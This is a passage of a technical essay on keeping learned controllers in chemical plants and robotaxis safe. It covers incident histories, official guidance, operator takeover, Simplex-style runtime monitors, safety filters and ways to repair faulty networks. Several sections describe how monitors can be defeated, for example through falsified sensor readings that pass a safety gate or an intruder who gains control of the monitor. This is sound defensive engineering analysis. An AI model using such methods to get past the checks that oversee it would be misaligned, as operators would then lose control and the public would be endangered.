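If nothing can replace the controller, the plant has to stop and later restart, and start-up is dangerous in a chemical plant. *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' safety bulletin for plant workers, lists the reasons. Instructions are often inexact, valves may be in the wrong position, and many plants need manual operation during start-up. Staff at continuous plants have little practice because start-ups are so rare, and they may be tired from long hours during the shutdown while managers press for production.

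The often-cited figures on start-up and shutdown incidents are harder to interpret than they seem. The CSB, the American agency that investigates chemical accidents, cites an industry body's finding that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. That finding comes from a 1995 book that relied on property-loss data published in 1992. The CSB also cites a 2010 study of refineries, in which half of incidents happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

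"Five times more often" could mean five times the rate per hour or five times as many incidents in total. If the invented plant takes 24 hours to start, one extra start-up carries as much risk as five days of normal running on the first reading. On the second, if the plant starts once a year, it carries as much risk as five years of normal running. The CSB also relays a finding that most incidents occur during start-up, which fits the second reading better. But AIChE counted only three start-ups of continuous equipment among 38 major incidents that the CSB had investigated since 1998. Those three killed 22 people. The CSB does not investigate a random sample, so its cases can't show which reading is right either. The evidence supports avoiding needless restarts, but it doesn't give a plant manager a number for the risk of a restart to weigh against the risk of leaving a controller in service.

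The closest case to a bad update is a 2008 explosion at Bayer CropScience in West Virginia. The company had shut down a pesticide unit for a long time to replace a pressure vessel and upgrade the control system. During the restart, a runaway reaction burst the vessel and killed two people. The CSB found that nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart, that the company had not applied its standard pre-start safety review to the control-system project, and that operators had too little training on the new system. These findings don't show that the new software was faulty. But the upgrade left operators performing an infrequent procedure with unfamiliar controls, and installing a new learned controller during a shutdown could do the same.

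Leaving the controller off can also be dangerous. At First Chemical in Mississippi in 2002, a distillation column exploded five weeks after its shutdown, injuring three workers. Staff believed they had isolated the column, but steam was leaking through manual valves and heating 1,200 gallons of chemical left inside until it decomposed. Somebody still needed to watch the temperature, even though the column had no production to control and an idle controller may have seemed harmless. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) advises continuing to monitor equipment that is on standby and not relying on one closed valve.

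Tools for managing these hazards already exist, including ways to assess operators' competence and analyse critical tasks, but Clarke (2022), in *The Hazards of Transient Operations*, argues that companies frequently apply them badly. A learned controller probably adds a difficulty. If its training data come mostly from steady running, they will include few start-ups, and the staff will have to handle start-ups, the hardest part of the job, without it.

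### The robotaxi that moved again

A driverless car has to choose its own safe state. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her at 18.6 mph. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. At 1.83 seconds it started moving again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before coming to rest at 8.8 seconds, and she was critically injured.

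Pulling over was a safety function, meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk need not be minimal. The investigation reported no hardware or software failure. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the collision software mistook the impact for one from the side. The software then worked as written for a side impact and tried to clear the road, when the car should have stayed still.

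A remote human supervisor could not have prevented the second movement, because the car was already pulling over when remote staff connected to it, within five seconds. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. He suspects that public criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in the road may have pushed the designers to make the car move quickly.

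Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its cars and said the update would have kept the car in this crash stationary. It estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to the Los Angeles Times article *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023). That is very rare for one car, but the same rate over the 200 million driverless miles that Waymo had covered by 2026 would mean 2 to 20 such crashes.

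### Fleets that stopped

Waiting for a person can add to congestion when a whole fleet does it. On 20 December 2025 a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to the same account, a surge in confirmation requests caused delays that added to the congestion.

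Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator gives the most detail. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. The first hours went well, but at about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their usual number, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. The company suspended rides at about 5.55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, including some in ordinary traffic jams rather than at dark signals. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve it in the remaining cases, which numbered fewer than 64.

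A remote staffing level based on independent requests fails when one event makes every car send the same request at once. For example, suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 40 a minute, which may be enough on a normal evening. If 400 cars send requests at once, the last one waits ten minutes for an answer.

The city's account of the evening was worse than the company's. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and one wait lasted 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a later hearing, the company apologised and agreed with officials that the city's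 emergency crews were doing too much of the work of moving stopped robotaxis, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. Some cars also blocked one another. Staff might have to free such cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car separately, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for technology law.

Experts largely agreed on the cause but stressed different remedies. Koopman blamed operational management, not the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo mainly reduced the need for remote staff. It added an alert for surges in requests and a way to tell the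 fleet about a regional blackout, so that cars need not contact staff at every dark traffic light, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should shorten the queue for remote help, but it also removes a human check from some crossings, so its safety depends on how well the cars judge those crossings alone.

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan because of what police called a system malfunction. Some stopped in the middle lane of a fast elevated road with traffic passing on both sides, and passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger saw a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries. China then stopped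 issuing new robotaxi licences, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

Stopping immediately and staying put would have been right for the Cruise car after its collision, but stopping in place was a bad outcome in Wuhan. No fixed rule gets both cases right. The car has to know what is around it, and a fault in the learned part may have damaged that knowledge. A stopped car also can't wait forever. Clark (2026) reports in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* that some Waymo cars stuck in holiday gridlock on 4 July 2026 ran out of battery.

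### What the security agencies advise

The main official guidance on switching off AI in industrial plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners published on 3 December 2025. It advises owners to make sure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. It also advises them to set thresholds for reverting, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for the AI's output.

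The agencies also recommend that supplier contracts specify when AI features can be disabled and give the operator control over disabling them. Owners should ask whether a product works on site without a constant connection to the supplier. If it doesn't, a lost connection could switch the controller off unexpectedly. The agencies also want the plant's existing safety and incident-response procedures to include plans for bypassing or replacing a failed AI system, so that staff do not have to improvise in an emergency.

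The guidance is voluntary and sets no numerical thresholds for falling back. That is understandable in a document meant for dams, traffic lights and chemical plants, because a limit in minutes that suited the reactor would be useless for a grid. But an owner could follow the advice on paper with a threshold so loose that it never triggers a fallback. A useful threshold has to be based on the process being controlled. In the reactor, it must lead to a handover within about five minutes, or less if the warming accelerates.

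Giving operators the power to disable the AI would have answered the question that staff at Yokkaichi kept phoning their manager about. But if they had used it because the valve movements looked strange, they would have stopped a controller that was working well. An intruder could also use an off switch to force the plant onto a fallback at a bad moment. The switch needs the same protection as any other command, but not so many passwords that the operator can't use it in time.

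### Can people take over?

Most of these plans end with a person taking control, and most measurements of how long this takes come from drivers. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, in which drivers took just under three seconds on average to respond. They were faster in urgent situations and slower with a phone in their hands. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take over when there was no urgency.

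A driver can have their hands on the wheel without yet being in control. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. The average driver may respond fast enough for many situations, but a safety case has to cover slow drivers too. These experiments probably also overstate how well people perform somewhat, since participants knew they were in a driving study.

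A plant operator usually has minutes to respond, but needs them to understand the problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from a failed controller has no such preparation. Bainbridge also argued that automation takes away the practice that keeps operators skilled, then calls on them in abnormal conditions, when they need more skill than usual. CISA and ASD's ACSC give a similar warning about AI, and add that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

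Alarms can use up the time operators have left to respond. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. That is about one every two and a half seconds, over roughly the time the reactor takes to reach its trip. In its guidance for industry, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association considers about ten alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset manageable. A learned controller with its own monitoring could add more alarms, and CISA and ASD's ACSC list false alarms from AI as a cause of distraction and unnecessary downtime.

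The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how dangerous a sudden handover can be. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude. Correct speed readings returned after about a minute and the flight controls still worked, so the aircraft had what it needed to recover, but the crew never recognised that it had stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

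The usual reply is that practice maintains the skill, and some evidence supports this. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even among pilots who said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The sample is small, and pilots get far more regular testing than most plant operators. Still, the results suggest that drills should emphasise diagnosis more than moving the controls.

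Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. In 2013 the American aviation regulator similarly encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions allowed. Routine periods on the fallback need not reduce output much. If the invented reactor ran on its PID loop for one eight-hour shift a month, that would be 96 of its 8,000 hours a year. With a tenth less feed during those hours, the plant would lose about 0.12% of its annual output. These shifts would also regularly test whether the PID loop still worked.

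Those quiet shifts would not prepare anyone for a stuck valve and 275 alarms. The CSB suggests using simulators for that, and a plant that trained its controller in a simulator already has most of what it needs to build one for its staff. No published study seems to have measured how well operators take over from a learned controller in a working plant, with or without such drills. The towns that ran their water systems by hand in 2026 show that people can take over when the process is slow. In the reactor, an operator who needs three minutes to understand the problem has between half a minute and two minutes left to save the batch, so the switch to the PID loop should be automatic.

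## How does a simpler controller take over from the learned one?

An automatic switch needs a rule for when to act, because switching too late can lose the batch and switching too early reduces output unnecessarily. The usual arrangement, the Simplex architecture, pairs a learned controller with a fallback controller and uses a safety monitor to choose between them. Engineers originally used it to test new controllers and upgrade running systems, but it has become a common way to limit the damage a neural network can do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the layer that protects such systems during operation.

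This design is attractive because engineers don't have to prove the neural network correct. The safety argument depends on the fallback controller and the monitor, which they can keep small enough to analyse.

### One control cycle

A typical Simplex system repeats these steps:

1. The sensors measure the process, and both controllers calculate a command.
2. The monitor checks that the learned command has arrived on time, and predicts the state that the process would reach if the actuator carried it out.
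3. If the fallback could still recover from that predicted state, the learned command goes to the actuator.
4. Otherwise the fallback's command goes to the actuator, and the fallback stays in charge.
5. When the process is well inside its normal range again, the monitor returns control to the learned controller.

The fallback also needs enough power over the process to undo what the learned controller did. If the reactor needs its coolant valve 85% open after an upset, a PID loop that can open it only to 60% is no use. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) formally requires the fallback to be able to act more strongly than the controller it replaces.

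### The recoverable set

For step 3, the monitor needs a quick test of whether a state is recoverable. Let x be the list of numbers that describe the process, each measured as a distance from its desired value. A common choice for the recoverable set is every state x for which

xᵀPx < 1

where P is a square table of weights. Multiplied out, xᵀPx is a weighted sum of squares and products. Suppose two numbers describe the reactor, with d for the degrees above 180 °C and r for the warming rate in degrees per minute, and its recoverable set is

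0.004 d² + 0.007 d·r + 0.02 r² < 1

When the reaction is at 188 °C and warming by 2 °C a minute, the left side is 0.45, so the PID loop can recover. If it is warming by 6 °C a minute instead, the left side is 1.31, and the loop would be too late. The accelerating reaction in the earlier example reached the PID loop's limit at 190 °C and 4 °C a minute, which is on the edge of the set.

To find P, engineers look for weights that make xᵀPx fall continuously while the fallback is in charge. A state that starts below 1 can then never climb back to 1, and the process settles at its setpoint. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a Lyapunov function. If the process under the fallback follows the linear equation dx/dt = Ax, the weights come from solving

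AᵀP + PA = −Q

for a chosen table Q that makes xᵀQx positive everywhere except at the setpoint. The value xᵀPx then changes at the rate −xᵀQx, so it always falls. Real processes are rarely linear, and this reasoning usually holds only near the setpoint. Engineers therefore shrink the set until it fits inside the region where they can show that the fallback works. The result leaves out some recoverable states, which is safe but makes the monitor switch earlier than necessary.

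Changing the neural network's weights does not require a new P, because this calculation does not use the network. P does need to be recalculated if the PID loop is retuned or a smaller coolant valve is installed.

Al-Eryani warns that people often confuse the recoverable set with the safe set, which contains all the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A reactor at 195 °C and still warming is in the safe set, because nobody has been harmed and its trip has not activated, but the PID loop can no longer save the batch. A monitor that switched controllers only at the edge of the safe set would do so too late for the fallback to recover the process.

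A monitor that tests only the present state can also act too late. Suppose it checks every half minute and finds the reactor at 188 °C, warming by 4 °C a minute. The value is 0.80, so the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge. The learned controller then closes the coolant valve. By the next check, the reactor is at 190.5 °C and warming by 6 °C a minute, and the value is 1.60. A monitor that predicted the effect of closing the valve would have blocked the command while the value was still 0.80.

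If the monitor approves only commands that lead to a recoverable state, the fallback can take over at every later check. This guarantee depends on accurately predicting the state each command will lead to. The monitor in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) makes this prediction with a nominal model of the process. A cruder solution is to switch to the fallback early, but the margin must then be wider than the process can move between two checks.

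### A pendulum with 24 microseconds to spare

Nesti and colleagues built a complete Simplex system around a Furuta pendulum, a laboratory device in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a pole balanced upright at its end. The pole moves quickly, which makes the device a good test of timing.

Their network takes four numbers, the two angles and their speeds, and returns one motor command. It has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and 769 adjustable parameters. They trained it in simulation with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the better half of a population of networks and varies them. The fallback controller multiplies each of the four deviations by a fixed number and adds the results.

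The control task runs every 4 ms and the monitor every 2 ms. The monitor calculates xᵀPx and checks whether a fresh command has arrived from the network. The fallback takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1, and the network regains control only when xᵀPx drops below 0.1. In the reported run, someone pushes the pendulum and the network drives it towards instability. The monitor switches to the fallback, which steadies the pole before the network resumes control.

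The worst end-to-end delay of the network's command, including its calculation and the communication between the two compartments, was 3.976 ms, which left 0.024 ms before the 4 ms deadline. The test covered only 40 seconds of running (10,000 samples, one every 4 ms), so a longer test could well find a slower case. A Linux patch that added 0.03 ms to the slowest cycle would make the network miss its deadline. The monitor is designed to catch the missing command and keep the pole up, but in a plant the equivalent would be a learned controller that keeps dropping out after a patch that did not change its weights.

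The monitor checked only the pendulum's current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires checking the predicted next state, because a single bad command between checks could move the pendulum to a state the fallback couldn't recover from. They left the prediction out because time and computing resources were limited and their estimate of the recoverable set was conservative, well inside the true set. They report that the problem never occurred in their experiments. To test the estimate, they simulated the fallback from points on the edge of the estimated set while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and it recovered every time. They say such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee. I think the experiment is good evidence that switching within milliseconds is practical, but weaker evidence that the switch always happens in time.

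### A rover under a simulated attack

Nesti and colleagues also put a Simplex system on a small four-wheeled rover, which had to drive about 20 metres along a corridor with two turns. It is hard to write equations that cover every way a rover can hit something, so they used distances instead of xᵀPx. A laser scanner measured the distance ahead and at 45 degrees to each side. Ten times a second, a network converted those three distances into a speed and a turning rate.

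The monitor defined three zones by distance to the nearest obstacle. The safe controller capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle one. In the innermost zone it stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. The zones prevented a collision when the rover drove towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safety stop came within one 100 ms cycle.

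In the simulated cyberattack, an outside user sent a multiplier over the internet that doubled the network's output, so the network could command 2 metres per second instead of 1. The rover weaved along the corridor and the monitor capped its speed several times, but the rover reached the end without a safety stop. Nesti and colleagues concede that this may not count as a proper cyberattack. The intruder could change only one number, through an opening the researchers had built for the purpose, and could not reach the monitor's compartment.

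The attack broke the design's assumption that the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. The researchers had relied partly on that limit when they judged small side zones sufficient. They had kept the zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor about two metres wide. The rover got through at twice the assumed maximum speed, but one successful run is weak evidence that the side zones were still large enough.

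### Correcting a command instead of switching

In its outer zones, the rover kept following the network and only limited its speed. A safety filter applies the same idea to any command. It looks for the command closest to the learned one that still meets a safety condition, usually one called a control barrier condition. Let h measure the distance to a limit, so that h is positive on the safe side and zero at the limit itself. With v for the learned command, the filter

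chooses u to minimise (u − v)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where α is a positive number that the engineer picks, and a model of the process gives dh/dt for each u. Under this condition, the remaining margin can shrink by at most a fixed fraction of itself per minute. It can therefore get ever smaller but never reach zero.

For the reactor, take 190 °C as the limit, so h = 190 − T. Suppose the reaction alone would warm the mixture by 6 °C a minute, and the coolant lowers that rate by u. The temperature then changes at 6 − u degrees a minute. With α = 0.5 per minute, the condition becomes

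u ≥ 6 − 0.5 · (190 − T)

At 186 °C the cooling must be at least 4. If the learned controller commands 5, the filter passes it on unchanged. If it commands 3, the filter raises the command to 4, which lets the mixture warm by 2 °C a minute. At 188 °C the filter requires 5, and at 190 °C it requires the full 6, which holds the temperature steady.

But suppose the coolant is warm that day and even a fully open valve achieves only 5. At 188 °C the filter can just meet the condition, while the mixture is still warming by 1 °C a minute. A minute later the condition requires 5.5, which no available command can achieve. The temperature is still below the limit, but something other than the filter now has to cut the feed.

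*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several drawbacks of safety filters. Finding a valid h for a complicated process with limited actuators is still an open problem. For some processes, finding the nearest command within a fixed time is also hard, and a late result may be as bad as no result.

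A filter disturbs the process less than a full switch because it keeps any harmless part of the learned command. A filter is less attractive if an intruder has taken over the learned controller, since the intruder could then hold the reactor just below the limit indefinitely. The filter also needs a command to correct, so a plant that takes its learned controller offline for a patch still needs a fallback.

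### Handing over without a jolt

Two controllers that each work well alone can make a process unstable if control keeps passing between them. If the same threshold is used for leaving the learned controller and returning to it, sensor noise near that threshold could cause a switch in almost every cycle. Engineers call this chattering, and it also wears out valves and motors. Safety filters can chatter too, as their corrections switch on and off near the limit.

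The pendulum uses separate thresholds, 1 and 0.1, for the two decisions. With the same thresholds, the reactor's PID loop would have to bring a steady temperature down below 185 °C before the learned controller could return. The necessary gap between the thresholds depends on the system. Jäger and colleagues tried three return thresholds on a simulated delivery robot and found no systematic effect on how well it followed its path. Their return region probably already lay far enough inside the region that triggered a switch.

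A minimum time between switches lets the disturbance from one handover die away before the next. For the reactor, this might be ten minutes. The minimum should delay only the return to the learned controller. If it also delayed the switch to the PID loop, a fault just after the learned controller resumed could heat the reactor for ten minutes before the PID loop could take over.

The two controllers' commands should also match at handover. Suppose the learned controller holds the coolant valve 70% open, while the PID loop running in the background has calculated 45%. That figure is unreliable because the loop's integral term has been accumulating an error that the loop could not correct. Switching directly would move the valve by 25 percentage points. To avoid the jump, the software can set the integral term to a new value just before handover. If the loop's other two terms add up to 10%,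 an integral term of 60% makes the loop start at 70%.

Matching the outputs suits a planned handover, such as switching to the PID loop before a patch, but it can be harmful in an emergency. If a fault has left the valve only 20% open, the PID loop would start from the command that caused the trouble. The loop should instead start from a setting known to cool the reactor, even if the valve jumps.

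Blending avoids the jump by gradually shifting weight from one command to the other. Jäger and colleagues point out that the two commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it.

### When the model of the process is wrong

The Simplex guarantee assumes that the monitor predicts correctly. Jäger and colleagues measured what happens when it doesn't, using a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. Their two fallback controllers were a faster and a slower version of a simple path-following rule. They injected faults into the main controller and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. The simplest fault reversed the controller's turning commands for three seconds. The table gives the robot's largest distance from the path in any run at each setting.

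| Prediction | Simulation matching the monitor's model | More realistic simulation | Real robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | Not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | Not tested | 0.89 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | Not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

One step was enough in 4,000 runs of a simulation whose physics matched the monitor's model exactly. With the same setting, the real robot strayed more than 11 metres. The model left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Ten steps were enough in the realistic simulation but not in two of nine set-ups on the robot. Only 15 steps kept the robot within the limit in all nine.

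The theory explained why prediction was necessary, but the researchers had to find how many steps ahead to predict by trial. Looking further ahead makes the monitor switch sooner, which reduces performance. For a plant, I would conclude that the monitor's settings need testing on the real equipment, and again whenever anything changes how the process responds. For example, if scale builds up in the reactor's cooling pipes, the monitor may predict 189 °C while the mixture reaches 191 °C.

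Jäger and colleagues mainly wanted to solve a different problem, that a single recoverable set has to cover the worst conditions the system might meet. They calculated separate sets in advance for bends of different sharpness. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates how sharp the coming bends are and uses only the sets that apply. In the reactor, a fixed limit of 190 °C might allow for the warmest coolant of the summer, while in winter the PID loop could recover from 193 °C. A monitor that accounted for coolant temperature could then leave the learned controller in charge for longer.

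The advance calculation took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback. On the robot, the monitor's decisions took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most, out of a 50 ms cycle. Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network drive along an urban test track, with 12 steps of prediction. Excluding switches at the start and end of the track, the fallback took over three times in three runs, for about a second at most. The robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. The method adds another estimate that can be wrong. If the monitor underestimates a bend, it will use a recoverable set that is too large.

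### False readings that reach both sides

A monitor that reads the same sensor as the learned controller can make the same mistake. The rover's network and monitor both depended on one laser scanner. If the reactor's shared thermometer reads 8 °C low while the mixture is really at 192 °C and warming by 4 °C a minute, the true value of xᵀPx is 1.23, but the monitor calculates 0.50 and does nothing. Only the trip would still act, because it has its own sensor.

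In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) measured this risk in a simulated local power grid with 26 solar installations. Software requested permission to feed in more solar power, and a safety gate checked whether the voltage would stay within limits. An attacker falsified the data from the solar installations in a way that standard error checks would barely detect. The gate used the same data and approved 95% of the unsafe requests. When it also checked the voltage against independent customer meters, it approved 3.1% of them.

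The independent check rejected 22% of safe requests. Xia had chosen requests near the voltage limit, so an ordinary day would probably bring fewer false rejections. Attacks designed against the new gate got 20% of unsafe requests through, even after Xia had closed one weakness. When Xia instead added the same meter readings to the grid's overall estimate, the tailored attacks succeeded 78% of the time.

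If an attacker can falsify one of the reactor's thermometers, the monitor needs at least three independent readings. With two that disagree, it can't tell which is false, but with three it can rely on the two that agree. Al-Eryani proves a general version of this requirement. If an attacker controls q readings, the monitor must be able to determine the safety-relevant state after losing any 2q of them. Otherwise the attacker can create readings that fit both a safe and an unsafe process, and no software can tell the two apart. The proof covers measurements without noise. With noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer guarantees safety.

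Below that threshold, the monitor can still protect the process by assuming the worst state that fits the readings. In Al-Eryani's simulation of a mobile phone network, a monitor that interpreted the readings as the attacker intended never switched to the fallback controller, and the load left its safe range after 16 steps. A monitor that assumed the worst case switched at step 13 and kept the load at 58% of the limit. However, an attacker who can push the process near the threshold can force a worst-case monitor to switch at will. A plant with a good fallback can tolerate this for a while, but a car can't if its fallback is an emergency stop.

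### A monitor with flaws of its own

An intruder who controls the monitor can leave a faulty learned controller in charge or switch to the fallback at a bad moment. A bug in the monitor can do the same. The attackers behind the Triton malware had similar power once they could rewrite the safety controllers' firmware.

Nesti and colleagues protect the monitor by running it in the compartment without internet access. On the pendulum, only that compartment can reach the sensors and the motor. Their hypervisor can also check the neural network's compartment for abnormal behaviour, shut it down and restore a trusted backup. The hypervisor remains a weak point shared by the compartments.

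Keeping the monitor simple was harder on the rover. The pendulum's monitor ran on a small real-time operating system, but the rover's ran on a cut-down version of Linux with ROS 2, a large robotics toolkit, because the laser scanner and motors needed ready-made drivers. Nesti and colleagues report that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly. A monitor like that will need security patches, and nothing supervises the network while someone installs them. In the meantime, the reactor could run on its PID loop, provided the loop is on a different computer, but the rover would have to stand still.

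### Needless switches and missed failures

A needless switch does little harm if the fallback is good. Suppose the reactor's monitor makes one false switch a week, and each puts the plant on the PID loop for two hours with a tenth less feed. Over a year, the plant spends about 95 hours on the loop this way and loses about as much output as it does to the monthly practice shifts on the PID loop. But if the fallback is a vehicle's emergency stop, every false alarm interrupts the journey.

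Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tried to reduce such stops in simulated driving. In an earlier design, a safety layer used a laser scanner and a provable detection method to brake for obstacles that the learned system had missed. It had no lane information, so it also braked for harmless objects beside the car's lane, and the car finished only one run in ten. The new version lets the safety layer use the lane markings detected by the learned system, and the car finished seven runs in ten. The car had no collisions with either version.

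Safety engineers normally forbid a safeguard from using information from the learned part, because a fault there could then spread to the safeguard. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable if the borrowed information neither feeds into the supervised function nor depends on it. By this definition, they count lane detection as independent of obstacle detection. I doubt that this holds in their test, where both outputs came from the same neural network and the same sensors, so one fault could plausibly corrupt both. They accept that the new design carries more risk than the old one if both functions fail, and they exclude that case from their guarantee. They also assume that sensors never fail and that obstacles stand still, so the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian crossing the road.

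Information can also flow from the safety layer to the planning software. Before braking, the safety layer can report an obstacle and request a new route. In a separate simulator, this let the car finish 29 of 39 runs that began with an undetected obstacle in its lane. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both directions together in one vehicle.

A monitor can also miss failures it wasn't designed to detect. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave simulated cars faulty route commands that skipped a required checkpoint, entered a restricted area or used up the fuel budget. The cars completed 44% of their journeys with or without a Simplex monitor that checked only for dangerous driving. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still finish its journey raised this to 73%.

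The reactor's monitor has the same limitation. A learned controller could hold the mixture at 180 °C while wasting coolant all year. Because xᵀPx would stay close to zero, the monitor would never switch to the simpler controller, and the waste would continue until someone noticed it and repaired the model.

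## How is a fault in the model repaired and rechecked?

Suppose staff at the invented reactor find that their learned controller opens the coolant valve only 54% when the mixture reaches 186 °C, instead of the required 60% or more. In a conventional program, an engineer could look for the line of code that produces the wrong value and correct it. A neural network has no such line, because its output is a sum of contributions from many neurons, and the weights behind those contributions also help to set the valve at other temperatures.

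The cause may also lie outside the network. Perhaps the training data included few hot afternoons, or the simulator's coolant was colder than the real coolant. Retraining with the same data and simulator would then probably reproduce the fault.

### Four ways to repair a controller

Full retraining starts again with the original data plus examples of the fault. It can fix almost any fault, including one planted through poisoned data if staff find and remove the bad examples. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) notes that retraining is slow, that the original data may be private or lost, and that retraining can change the network arbitrarily and add new bugs. It estimates that an image-recognition network with about 730,000 parameters takes days or weeks to train. Many controllers are smaller and train faster, but each retrained version still needs a complete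 recheck.

Fine-tuning continues training the existing network on a small set of new examples. It is usually quicker than retraining from scratch and doesn't need the old data, but the new examples do nothing to preserve the network's earlier good behaviour. The result also depends heavily on settings such as how much each training step changes the weights.

In constrained editing, engineers specify a region of inputs and the outputs they will allow there, then calculate the smallest weight change that meets the requirement. This takes seconds or minutes for a small network and produces a proof that the edited network meets the requirement throughout that region. Engineers must be able to state the requirement precisely, which is easier for "valve at least 60% open" than for "drive sensibly near a school".

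An outside rule acts on the model's output without changing its weights, as the safety filter does when it corrects commands at run time. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes another version for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. A neural network compresses the system's multi-gigabyte lookup tables, and a table alongside the network supplies provably correct answers. This works because the original tables define the right answer for every situation, but the reactor has no such table.

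Rules outside the model can also serve as a temporary fix. In spring 2026, some Waymo cars could slow for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. According to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated the maps in all affected cars by 20 April, while it was still developing the permanent remedy.

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Main side effect |
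| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full retraining | Days or weeks for a large network | Almost any fault, if the data are right | Any response may change |
| Fine-tuning | Seconds to hours | Faults that the new examples show | Loss of earlier good behaviour |
| Constrained editing | Seconds to minutes for a small network | A region that engineers can specify | Smaller changes outside the region |
| Outside rule | As long as the rule takes to write and test | Situations that the rule can recognise | Lost output or service; the fault stays in the model |

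### Calculating the smallest change

Many networks use neurons that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A network built this way is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of straight segments joined at folds. Suppose the reactor's controller were a tiny network of this kind, with d for the degrees above 180 °C and v for the valve opening in percent:

v = 40 + 3 · max(0, d) − 2 · max(0, d − 4)

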